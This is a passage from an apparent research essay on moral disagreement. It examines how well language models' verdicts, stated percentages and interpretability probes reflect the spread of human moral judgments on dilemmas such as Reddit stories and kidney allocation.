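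A vote count determines an item's row in the table but not its column. The diary item, at 97 to 3, could belong with the responsibilities of parents or with the punishment of heretics. The first is much more plausible, but the reasons for thinking so come from what people know about diaries and humiliation, not from the count.

### Whether division implies instability

Division among readers does not by itself show that their judgments are unstable. Suppose 60 readers blame the man and 40 clear him. Concluding that one side is mistaken and that reflection should expose the mistake requires three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the two sides disagree about the same question, that the question has one correct answer, and that careful people would find it.

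Tersman calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the most favourable circumstances human inquirers could hope to achieve. Philosophers have long argued about how much actual disagreement is radical. The best-known attempt to find an example in empirical research is by John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, who drew on work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Certain kinds of violence were more common among white Americans in the South than in the North, and Cohen and Nisbett attributed the difference to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, who could deter cattle thieves with a reputation for violent retaliation.

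Doris and Plakias argue that this difference would probably survive ideal conditions. A northerner and a southerner can agree on all the facts, such as who said what and how much a punch would hurt, and still disagree about whether the insult justifies the punch. Neither ignorance nor any other obvious distortion seems to explain the disagreement.

The argument is plausible but has a gap, which its proponents partly acknowledge. Perhaps few people on either side have examined their attitudes to honour systematically, and some philosophers count that lack of reflection as itself a distortion. Cohen and Nisbett compared what people think, but the claim about radical disagreement concerns what they would think after trying to make their beliefs coherent. A southerner might decide that reputation no longer protects anyone's cattle, or a northerner might decide that he undervalues self-respect.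 Without judgments made after such reflection, the difference is only a good candidate for a radical disagreement.

Disputes among philosophers offer more direct evidence, because the participants know one another's arguments and have spent years on them. Utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes an action right, and egalitarians and libertarians still disagree about what justice requires. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to conclude that such disputes are permanent, since people have reasoned about morality free of religious constraint for only a short time. Tersman also cites studies suggesting that experts have clear majority views on several contested practical questions. Even so, disagreement that has lasted through decades of argument is strong evidence that people can think carefully about a moral question and still disagree.

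Whether people expect contested verdicts to change depends partly on their theory of morality. Realists tend to explain disagreement by factors that reflection could remove, such as false beliefs about the effects of the death penalty, self-interest, prejudice and lack of imagination. Many therefore expect views to converge as conditions improve, though they needn't expect convergence on every question, since some may have no determinate answer. Enoch argues in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that disagreement about right and wrong doesn't undermine realism, and he allows that some moral claims may hold only within a particular culture.

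Relativists think that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or group. On the wedding, readers who rank partners first and readers who rank siblings first could reason perfectly from their own standards and remain split 60 to 40. Reflection would still correct anyone who had misapplied a standard. The usual objection is that relativism implies the readers don't really disagree. If one means "wrong by my standards" and another means "not wrong by mine", both can be right, yet they take themselves to be contradicting each other. Some relativists reply that the readers' attitudes conflict, such as their desires about how people behave.

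Pluralists hold that there are several genuine values and no single correct way to rank them in every case. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* argues that the ethics of honour differs from liberal ethics even more deeply than Doris and Plakias supposed, which strengthens their case for radical disagreement. But it concludes that the evidence supports "not antirealism, but pluralism", because honour's principles have lasting appeal and seem morally plausible in some settings. On this view, loyalty to a partner and loyalty to a sister both matter in the wedding case. Readers could fully appreciate the other side's reasons without changing their verdicts, or they could decide that either choice was acceptable.

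Careful follow-up studies could help to distinguish these views. Movement towards one verdict would favour the kind of realism that predicts convergence, while agreement within groups that share standards, but not between them, would fit relativism better. But the experiments on discussion have been far too short to approach ideal conditions. It is safer for dataset builders to record each person's verdict after reflection without assuming that the verdicts will agree or split.

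Reflection might also lower people's confidence without changing their verdicts. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues, much as Sidgwick did, that a belief isn't knowledge if someone else denies it and one has no more reason to suspect that person of error than oneself. A reader who blames the man could become less sure after learning that 40% of equally careful readers clear him, but still lean towards blame. A dataset that stores only verdicts would not record this change.

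McGrath limits her argument to questions on which opinion is fairly balanced, and treats being an outlier as a reason not to regard someone as an equally reliable judge. This is sensible when the outlier denies that pain is bad, but risky as a general rule, because an early opponent of a universally accepted cruelty would also have been an outlier. Screening annotators by how often they agree with the majority is risky for the same reason.

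### Delphi and the authority of the crowd

These questions became a public dispute when *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a language model that judges everyday conduct. Given "helping a friend", it outputs "It's good", and given "helping a friend spread fake news", it outputs "It's bad". The team trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments from crowds. On examples it had not seen, Delphi gave the expected judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model of that period. A public demonstration received more than four million queries.

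Critics including Talat and colleagues objected that a crowd's verdicts carry no moral authority, so a system like Delphi that predicts them has none either. An act isn't wrong just because most people condemn it, and the crowd may have judged hastily or shared a prejudice. Delphi's high accuracy doesn't answer this objection, because the test measured how well it matched judgments from the same collection.

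Jiang and colleagues call their approach descriptive. It aims to predict people's moral judgments, which doesn't require endorsing them. This reply is good but incomplete. Historians and anthropologists describe moral codes without adopting them, and a machine that can't predict what people find offensive will often offend them. In Kierans and colleagues' terms, however, Delphi addresses the value problem of predicting a population's judgments but not the norm problem of justifying a judgment.

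The reply works only while everyone treats the output as a description of people's views. The votes can support "Most people in this group would disapprove", which is a claim about people, but "It's bad" is a claim about the act. The paper blurs this difference by calling the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" and speaking of teaching machines a moral sense. It also reports that other researchers have used Delphi to steer artificial agents towards social norms and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Those uses turn a prediction about people's judgments into a standard for conduct, which somebody has to justify.

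The paper's appeal to philosophy doesn't supply that defence. The paper presents Rawls's 1951 essay as a proposal for "crowdsourcing moral opinions of a wide variety of people". This is partly right, since Rawls wanted judgments from many people on many kinds of cases, so that individual quirks would cancel out, and he thought people of any race or class could be competent judges. But he admitted only judgments that met his conditions, and wrote that no others were "of any concern" for his purpose. He also distinguished his project from a psychological or sociological study of moral judgments, which is closer to what Delphi's training data provide. To use those data in the way Rawls proposed, a researcher would first have to find out which of the 1.7 million judgments came from people who knew the facts, heard both sides and had no stake in the answer.

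## How language models answer when people disagree

Delphi gives one verdict on each act, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers can therefore ask it a moral question repeatedly and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of people's votes. If the two matched, models could supply vote shares for the many stories that have few human votes.

### Everyday dilemmas

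*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* made this comparison with stories posted on r/AmItheAsshole in late 2024. Models learn from large amounts of Reddit text, so they might reproduce a thread's verdict from memory. To reduce this risk, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's phrasing, then asked it three times whether the result still looked like a forum post. They kept only the 7.2% of stories that it never flagged. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, or 32 per dilemma. Each verdict is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

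The team asked ten models for a verdict and a reason, repeating each dilemma as many times as it had human verdicts. If a share $p_i$ of people found the conduct in dilemma $i$ acceptable, and a share $q_i$ of a model's answers did, the distance between them is

$$\Delta_i = |p_i - q_i|.$$

In the wedding story, 40% of readers clear the man, so a model that cleared him every time would have a distance of 0.6.

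The GPT models had an average distance of 0.25 from the human votes, and the Claude models 0.28. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model reduced the distance to 0.22. All of them came close to the human votes when at least 90% of people agreed. When the votes were nearly even, the distance rose to about 0.3 for the mixture of models and 0.34 for the GPT models. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

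The overall averages are less informative than they look. The researchers sorted the dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size by how many people took the majority side. Two imaginary models, one that always gives the majority verdict and one that tosses a fair coin, would have roughly these distances:

| People on the majority side | Always gives the majority verdict | Splits its answers evenly |
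|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The GPT models have the same average as a model that always gives the majority verdict and a model that ignores the story, so the results for each group are more informative. The GPT models often recognise a consensus, which a model that ignores the story can't do, but their answers are much too one-sided when people disagree.

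The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. A classifier picked out the moral values mentioned in each reason, and the team sorted these into 60 kinds. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions by models and 35.2% by people. Nine of the ten were the same for both, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The difference was smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale from 0 (every reason mentions the same value) to 1 (an even spread), people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Much of the overall difference may arise because people bring up different values for different stories, whereas models keep mentioning autonomy and care. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* also found that even when a newer model gave the same label as most annotators, it put different weight on grounds such as harm, respect and promise-keeping.

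The team made the models' verdicts more varied by adding people's values to the prompt. For each answer, they drew a few values at random, in proportion to how often commenters mentioned them on that topic, and asked the model to judge by those. This reduced the average distance from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The 5-point figure is surprisingly low, because 32 answers from a model with exactly the right probability would miss an even split by about seven points on average by chance. The added variety also comes from human comments, so the result doesn't show that the models already contained the right spread.

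### Kidney patients and coin tosses

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with simpler cases. They gave language models 14 choices between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People had faced the same choices in an earlier study. Each model went through the set 60 times.

People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. The figures for eight models ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%. The models' figures must count departures from each model's own usual choice, because Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest figure, preferred patients with fewer dependants when most people preferred the opposite. The models were therefore consistent even where they disagreed with most people. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in dilemmas about self-driving cars,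 where people's preferences are graded and models' are almost deterministic.

Dickerson and colleagues also used the easy and hard choices from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. The models agreed with people on the easy choices, but on several hard ones, most models consistently chose the patient whom most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity.

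A person can also be undecided, which a forced choice hides. When the researchers let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, people used that option across most of the choices, while models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

The team gave four open models further training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate. But some of this mismatch was unavoidable because the models weren't told whose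 decision they were predicting. If a fifth of people flipped a coin on each case, a model that flipped at the same rate would still make four-fifths of its flips on decisions where the person had made a choice.

### Why repeated answers are not a sample of people

When researchers survey people at random, each new respondent brings the result closer to the population's view. Repeating a question to a model only gives a better estimate of that model's own probabilities. Suppose a share $p$ of a population blames the man in the wedding story, and a model blames him with probability $q$ each time. If $\hat q$ is the share of $n$ independent answers that blame him, its expected squared error as an estimate of $p$ is

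$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat q-p)^2] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}.$$

More answers reduce only the second term. If $p$ is 60% and $q$ is 95%, a million answers will put the share who blame him at about 95%.

The value of $q$ also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. For a choice between two one-word verdicts, changing the temperature from 1 to $T$ changes $q$ to

$$q_T = \frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T}+(1-q)^{1/T}}.$$

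A probability of 90% becomes 75% at a temperature of 2 and 99% at a temperature of 0.5. A population has no equivalent setting. On the Moral Dilemma Dataset, GPT-4o-mini's average distance rose from 0.25 to 0.34 when the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.

Asking one model the same question many times is more like asking one annotator many times, which measures how much one person's answers vary rather than how much people disagree. Dickerson and colleagues defend their comparison on practical grounds, because many users may put the same question to one deployed model. This is a good reason to care about how much the model's answers vary, but those answers still aren't a sample of the public's views.

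Newer models have the same limitation, though to very different degrees. *CogGym* (2026), which compares people and models on tasks from studies of human cognition, measured how much of the variation between people reappears when a model answers repeatedly at a temperature of 1. The figure was 72% for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

An obvious remedy is to have the model answer in the role of many different people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) points out that this approach assumes a model given a description of someone answers like a random person who fits it. If so, the description should predict the model's answers about as well as it predicts real people's answers.

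*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives an example where that fails. Thirty people rated the statement "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5, and 31 models answered repeatedly in the role of each person. One model's average rating was 1.99, close to the human average of 2.07, but 552 of its 560 ratings were 2. Across all models, the correlation between a person's rating and the model's average rating in that person's role was only 0.05. A model can match a group's average without reproducing the differences between its members. Personas didn't help much on the Moral Dilemma Dataset either, where models given an age and gender drawn from those of the forum's commenters had distances similar to the Claude models'.

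### Asking for the split directly

Researchers can also ask a model what percentage of people would give each verdict. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared this method with repeated sampling on five datasets. The datasets cover hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. None of these tasks poses a moral dilemma, though judging hate speech comes fairly close.

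The study had 60 set-ups, which combined five model sizes, two ways of getting a distribution (asking for a percentage or sampling ten answers), prompts with and without examples, and three kinds of reasoning. In the first kind, ordinary chat models answered at once. In the second, the same models were prompted to reason first. The third used DeepSeek-R1 models, trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

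Asking the model for a percentage predicted which items divide annotators better than sampling did in 95% of comparisons. On the most divided items, it came closer to the actual split in 98% of comparisons. Sampling was usually better at finding the majority label.

The effect of reasoning was less clear. On the most divided items, the DeepSeek-R1 models beat the ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons, and Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of training harms predictions of disagreement. These are the average distances on those items, over all five datasets and all model sizes:

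| | No examples in the prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Chat model, told to reason first | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 models | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Without examples, the DeepSeek-R1 models did worse than chat models that reasoned first but slightly better than chat models that answered at once. These differences are also minor compared with the models' failure to beat a constant answer of 50%. The team chose items where between a third and a half of annotators took the minority side, so always answering 50% would give a distance of at most 0.17, and every average in the table is worse than that.

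Researchers looked for the reason DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the related chat model in 40 cases. R1's answers usually relied on the assumption that all annotators would apply the written guidelines in the same way, whereas the chat model's answers took into account how people from different backgrounds might read the text. That assumption could be a side effect of training R1 on problems with one right answer.

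Current models estimate the answers to survey questions fairly well. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures a model's accuracy by how many real respondents it would take to get an equally accurate estimate. The number was about 23 for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The median Scruples anecdote has only eight votes, so a model this accurate on moral stories would be a useful supplement to them. But survey questions are short, and votes on a long account of a family quarrel may be harder to predict.

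Even with these models, averaging repeated runs improves the estimates very little. The errors of two independent runs had a correlation between 0.92 and 0.96. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging two runs reduces the squared error by 2.5%, and averaging more runs can reduce it by at most 5% in total. Averaging the answers of sixteen simulated individuals didn't help either, and it made GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates worse.

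Whether a model acknowledges disagreement also depends on its task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including 100 evenly divided anecdotes from Scruples. The models often called a question debatable when the prompt offered that option. When comparing two written answers, one for each side, they were much more likely to pick a winner, even though they could declare a tie. A model that seems balanced in conversation may therefore give one-sided grades when used to evaluate answers to contested questions.

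### Whether models waver where people divide

A model's repeated answers might still be useful as a warning. They could be most variable on the stories that divide people, even if their proportions are wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, seem at first to have found this. They took 2,939 forum stories from early 2025, had a fifth model rewrite each in eleven ways, and recorded how often four models changed their verdicts:

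| Change to the story | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as removing a sentence or adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Short additions meant to persuade, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| New point of view, such as retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect, although the paper treats them as harmless. It compares the 7.5% rate for surface edits with a noise level of 8.3%, which is the share of unedited stories on which three runs did not all agree. With two possible verdicts, three runs disagree between one and a half and three times as often as a single new answer differs from the usual one, so the comparable noise level is closer to 3–6%. The effect of changing the point of view is far too large to be noise, although a retelling can also change how responsible someone seems.

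According to the paper, instability "concentrates in morally ambiguous cases". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 of the stories 15 times and measured ambiguity by how much its verdicts varied, not by how divided the human vote was. Stories with more varied verdicts were also more likely to get a different verdict after an edit, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 in the body of the paper and 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract. Some correlation is inevitable, because a model that gives its usual verdict only 60% of the time will depart from it 40% of the time even when the story hasn't been edited.

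They also treated the type of verdict, again the model's rather than the forum's, as a sign of ambiguity. When a model blamed nobody, its verdict changed in 54.0% of edited versions, compared with 8.9% when it blamed the other party.

Changes to the instructions had even larger effects. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited stories, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When the prompt contained only the story, with no request for a verdict, the models blamed its author in 9.2% of cases instead of 38.2%. Any measure of how often a model's verdicts change therefore depends partly on the prompt. Changes to the instructions altered 19.4% of verdicts from four reasoning models, so these models were not clearly more consistent.

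One finding suggests that some stories are hard for models in general. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for places in the written reasoning of three models where a model rechecked its conclusion. When one model did this on a story, the others did so 85.2% of the time. The stories with the most rechecking also produced the most disagreement between models. Checking the forum's votes on these stories would show whether people disagree about them too.

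Language models have not matched human votes well in the available comparisons. On the most divided stories in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, models often settled on one verdict. Ni and colleagues found that the percentages models stated tracked controversy better than sampled answers did, but still only moderately. The variance of the stated percentages had an average correlation with the variance of human labels of about 0.37 for hate speech and about 0.1 for posts with ambiguous emotions.

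Newer models' answers may vary too little for the variation to be very useful. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical moral questions days or weeks apart. Two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and a third model, Luna, did so 85.6% of the time. Changing the wording of a yes-or-no question had much larger effects than repeating it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Each model kept its verdict on nine or ten of the pairs, with and without extended reasoning. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, but the result suggests that simply rewording a scenario seldom changes these models' verdicts.

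### Consistency without better judgment

Training a model to waver less might not improve its verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried to improve a small model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had the model, Gemma-4 4B, argue about each from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, then judged them against each other in pairs. Training made it more likely to produce the kinds of argument that won.

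They then tested the model on other material:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more likely to give the same answer when the options changed places. But it sided with the narrator almost as often as before, accepted users' assumptions more readily and did slightly worse at understanding fables. It also used more words like "must" and made fewer concessions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may take the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied.

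The experiment used only one small model, with a single run of each version, so larger models might respond differently. The tests of judgment are also indirect, since choosing the moral of a fable is partly a test of reading. The experiment is still a clear counterexample to the idea that greater consistency must come with better judgment. A model that answers "acceptable" to everything would be an even simpler counterexample, because rewording the story would never change its verdict.

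Stability under rewording also differs from reflective stability. Moving the wedding from May to June gives no new reason to blame or excuse the man, so a good judge should ignore the change. Reflection does supply reasons, and a good judge may have to change the verdict in response. A test of reflective stability would therefore have to present relevant facts and strong arguments for both sides, along with some weak arguments to separate models that respond to reasons from models that change their verdicts under any pressure. Passing the test would show only how a model's own verdicts respond to reasons. To learn whether annotators would respond the same way, researchers would still have to ask them.

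*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It has two rounds of human votes on 100 dilemmas, called System 1 and System 2 after the psychological distinction between quick and deliberate thinking. Models' verdicts matched the first vote on 62% to 88% of the dilemmas, depending on the model, and matched the second at a similar rate. If the two votes were usually the same, a model that matched one would usually match the other, so it would be more informative to examine the dilemmas where people's second vote differed from their first.

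## What probes of moral judgment have been found to read

A model's answers depend on the prompt and the temperature, so some researchers examine its hidden states instead. They train probes on these states, or change the states and see how the answers shift. A probe that scores well on a moral dataset may detect moral content, but it may also detect whether something is good or bad in any sense, the presence of a word such as "morally", or the views of a character the model is playing.

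### Moral verdicts and other evaluations

Liga and colleagues tested whether the parts of a model that affect its moral verdicts are specific to morality. They examined 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A first search, using 73 moral pairs of phrases and 32 neutral ones, picked out ten attention heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral prompts. (An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of the current one.)

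The team then wrote new pairs, in which a small change makes one version better than the other. Five annotators checked them, and 227 pairs passed:

| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
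| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

In the main tests, each phrase ended in "is morally" or just "is". The team scored a verdict by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones. To measure what a head does, they ran the model on the worse phrase but replaced that head's output with its output for the better phrase. If this changes the verdict on pair $i$ by $e_{ih}$, the share of head $h$ in the total effect is

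$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|}.$$

Most of a model's attention heads can appear specific to morality if the moral and neutral pairs also differ in wording. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly different effects on the original moral and neutral pairs, but the two sets also had different endings and answer words. The average effect was only 3% larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms with the same ending and answer words.

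On the new pairs, the ten heads carried about the same share of the effect for moral verdicts as for verdicts about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The ten heads carried four to five times the share of ten random heads. When the prompt included "morally", removing them reduced the typical model's preference for the better version of a pair by 23% for moral pairs and 28% for the other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for random heads.

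The heads are not specific to judging conduct. In prompts without "morally", they carried as large a share when the phrase described good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle. Liga and colleagues also found a direction that affects every kind of verdict. They averaged the difference in hidden states between the better and worse versions of the non-moral pairs, then added the average to the hidden state for other phrases. In all 14 models, this made verdicts on moral phrases more favourable too.

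A probe trained to predict "in the wrong" could easily find this general direction. It might then give the wedding story a bad score because a family quarrel is sad, whether or not the man is at fault. A test set of forum stories would need to include sad ones in which nobody did anything wrong.

The models did represent which standard was at stake. A linear classifier reading the output of the ten heads identified the standard for 83% of phrases, where guessing would get 20%. The team also wrote 23 pairs of closely matched phrases, only one of which was moral, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening one's own. A classifier picked out the moral phrase 90% of the time. However, this information had only a small influence on verdicts. When the team removed a direction that carries it from eight models, the preference for the better version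 of a moral pair fell by 2–11% in seven of them.

Most people can easily tell which version of each short phrase in these experiments is better, so the experiments don't show how models process a conflict like the wedding. The result also depends on the form of the answer. When the models chose between phrases labelled A and B, only six or seven of the 14 were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets.

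### Features that respond to the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also examined features, which come from a tool called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions out of a large learned set, and each direction is a feature. In one such set, for Llama-3.2-1B, 91 features distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. The team then swapped the last words of the prompts:

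| Phrases | Average activity with the original ending | Average activity with the swapped ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 ("morally") | 0.007 ("typically") |
| Neutral | 0.001 ("typically" and similar words) | 0.096 ("morally") |

The new pairs confirmed that the features were mostly responding to the word "morally". This held in all 14 sets of features, which came from seven of the models. When a descriptive phrase about a harvest or a strawberry ended in "is morally", the features were 70–99% as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. "Ethically" produced about four fifths as much activity as "morally", "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had hardly any effect, so the features were responding to the word at the position where the team read the hidden state.

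The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a phrase, so they may have missed features that do follow moral content. The cue word "morally" can mislead a researcher who compares moral texts with neutral texts worded differently. But if every forum story ends with the same question, the word can't help a probe separate the authors people blame from those they clear.

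### Directions for moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a model represents care, fairness, loyalty and other moral concerns as one thing or several by measuring the cosine between the directions of six probes, one for each concern. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the average over all pairs of probes was 0.26, so the directions were mostly distinct but overlapped somewhat. Six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) averaged only 0.013, even though their probes were just as accurate.

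This comparison probably exaggerates how special morality is. The six moral concerns are varieties of one subject, and six kinds of sport might overlap in the same way, whereas tense and topic have little to do with each other. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that a comparison with emotional but non-moral sentences is still missing. The choice of neutral sentences also affects the measured overlap. The average cosine for six non-moral concepts rose to 0.53 when they shared one set of neutral sentences instead of each having its own matched set.

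The same study trained probes on 300 short dilemmas that set one moral concern against another. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The directions of a dilemma's two concerns accounted for about 12% of the dilemma's own direction, measured by squared length, compared with about 4% for two unrelated concerns. The paper concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment".

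That conclusion goes beyond the labels, which only separate dilemmas from neutral sentences. The other 88% of the direction could reflect anything that dilemmas have and neutral sentences lack, such as drama. A better test would compare evenly balanced conflicts with lopsided ones between the same two concerns. Researchers would need people's votes to tell the balanced conflicts from the lopsided ones.

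The cosines also don't show whether a model uses these directions when it answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested this by editing hidden states in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five foundations, the team averaged the hidden states for about 200 scenarios that violate it and subtracted the average for other scenarios, such as breaches of social convention.

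The researchers first tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In all seven base models, which had no instruction training, posts with a given label scored higher on the matching direction than comparison posts did. Some of these differences may have been small, because the paper reports only that a labelled post outscored a comparison post more than 55% of the time, at the best layer. The researchers also kept only posts with one confident label, which excluded posts where people saw different moral concerns.

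Adding a direction to the hidden state changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the size of the edit. The edits also shifted answers about political ideology. But the questionnaire measures how much weight a model gives to concerns such as loyalty, so it doesn't test whether an edit would change the verdict on a specific case, such as a man who puts loyalty to his partner above loyalty to his sister.

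### Ethical theories and conflict between probes

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained a separate probe on each of the five parts of ETHICS, whose labels come from cases where annotators agreed. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy reached 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. The duty probe also worked fairly well on virtue, but the commonsense probe was close to chance on justice. If the model reduced all of ethics to one scale from good to bad, a probe trained on one part should also work on the others.

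Xu and colleagues conclude that models represent the theories separately, but differences in wording are a likely reason for much of the probes' failure to transfer. The five parts of ETHICS contain different kinds of question, and Xu's team later found that the probes relied partly on the wording of the benchmark's templates. When Liga and colleagues kept the wording similar across standards, the direction from better to worse was much the same for moral and non-moral norms, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94.

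Xu and colleagues also combined two probes into a measure of conflict. If the duty probe gives an act a probability $p_d$ of being acceptable and the utilitarian probe gives it $p_u$, the score is

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|.$$

The second factor reduces the score when either probe's probability is close to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give a conflict score of 0.68, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.04.

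The team had models answer each scenario ten times. Answers varied more in the quarter of scenarios with the most conflict than in the quarter with the least. The team compared the conflict score with the spread of a model's own answers, not of people's, so the result does not show that hidden states can be used to detect cases people disagree about. The team also acknowledges that a scenario's difficulty could affect both the score and the spread. A low score is ambiguous because the two probes may agree or may both be guessing.

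Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tracked how models' use of ethical theories changed during their written reasoning. Models judged 1,200 scenarios in four steps, and a separate language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. The leading theory changed in 55–58% of moves from one step to the next, but it often had only about 35 points, so a small shift in emphasis could put another theory ahead.

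The probes predicted these divisions from hidden states, with a KL divergence 17–22% below that of a baseline. One scoring model assigned the points, so the target resembles a soft label but doesn't record disagreement among people. Human annotators checked some of the divisions, and the average cosine similarity between their divisions and the model's was 0.86. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because giving every theory 20 points would score 0.82 against the paper's example of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points.

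Huang and colleagues also edited hidden states while the models reasoned. The edits strengthened the link between keeping to one theory and answering correctly in Qwen2.5-72B, but removed it in Llama-3.3-70B. In the unedited models, reasoning that often switched theories was 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasive attacks, which measure resistance to pressure rather than reflective stability.

### Whose opinion a probe finds

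Some probes need no labels. Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, adds "Yes" and then "No" to a statement such as "The author was in the wrong", and trains a probe to score both versions. If the scores are $p^+$ and $p^-$, CCS minimises the average of

$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is zero when either score is 0. A direction with these properties is meant to track what the model represents as true.

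Other directions can have the same properties. Suppose every story in the training set mentions what the author's mother thinks. A probe that gives 1 when the added word matches her opinion, and 0 when it doesn't, has a loss of zero. This probe tracks her opinion, which may differ from the model's view, the public's or anyone's considered judgment. Farquhar and colleagues warned in 2023 that a probe of this kind may capture a different feature from the one its makers intended.

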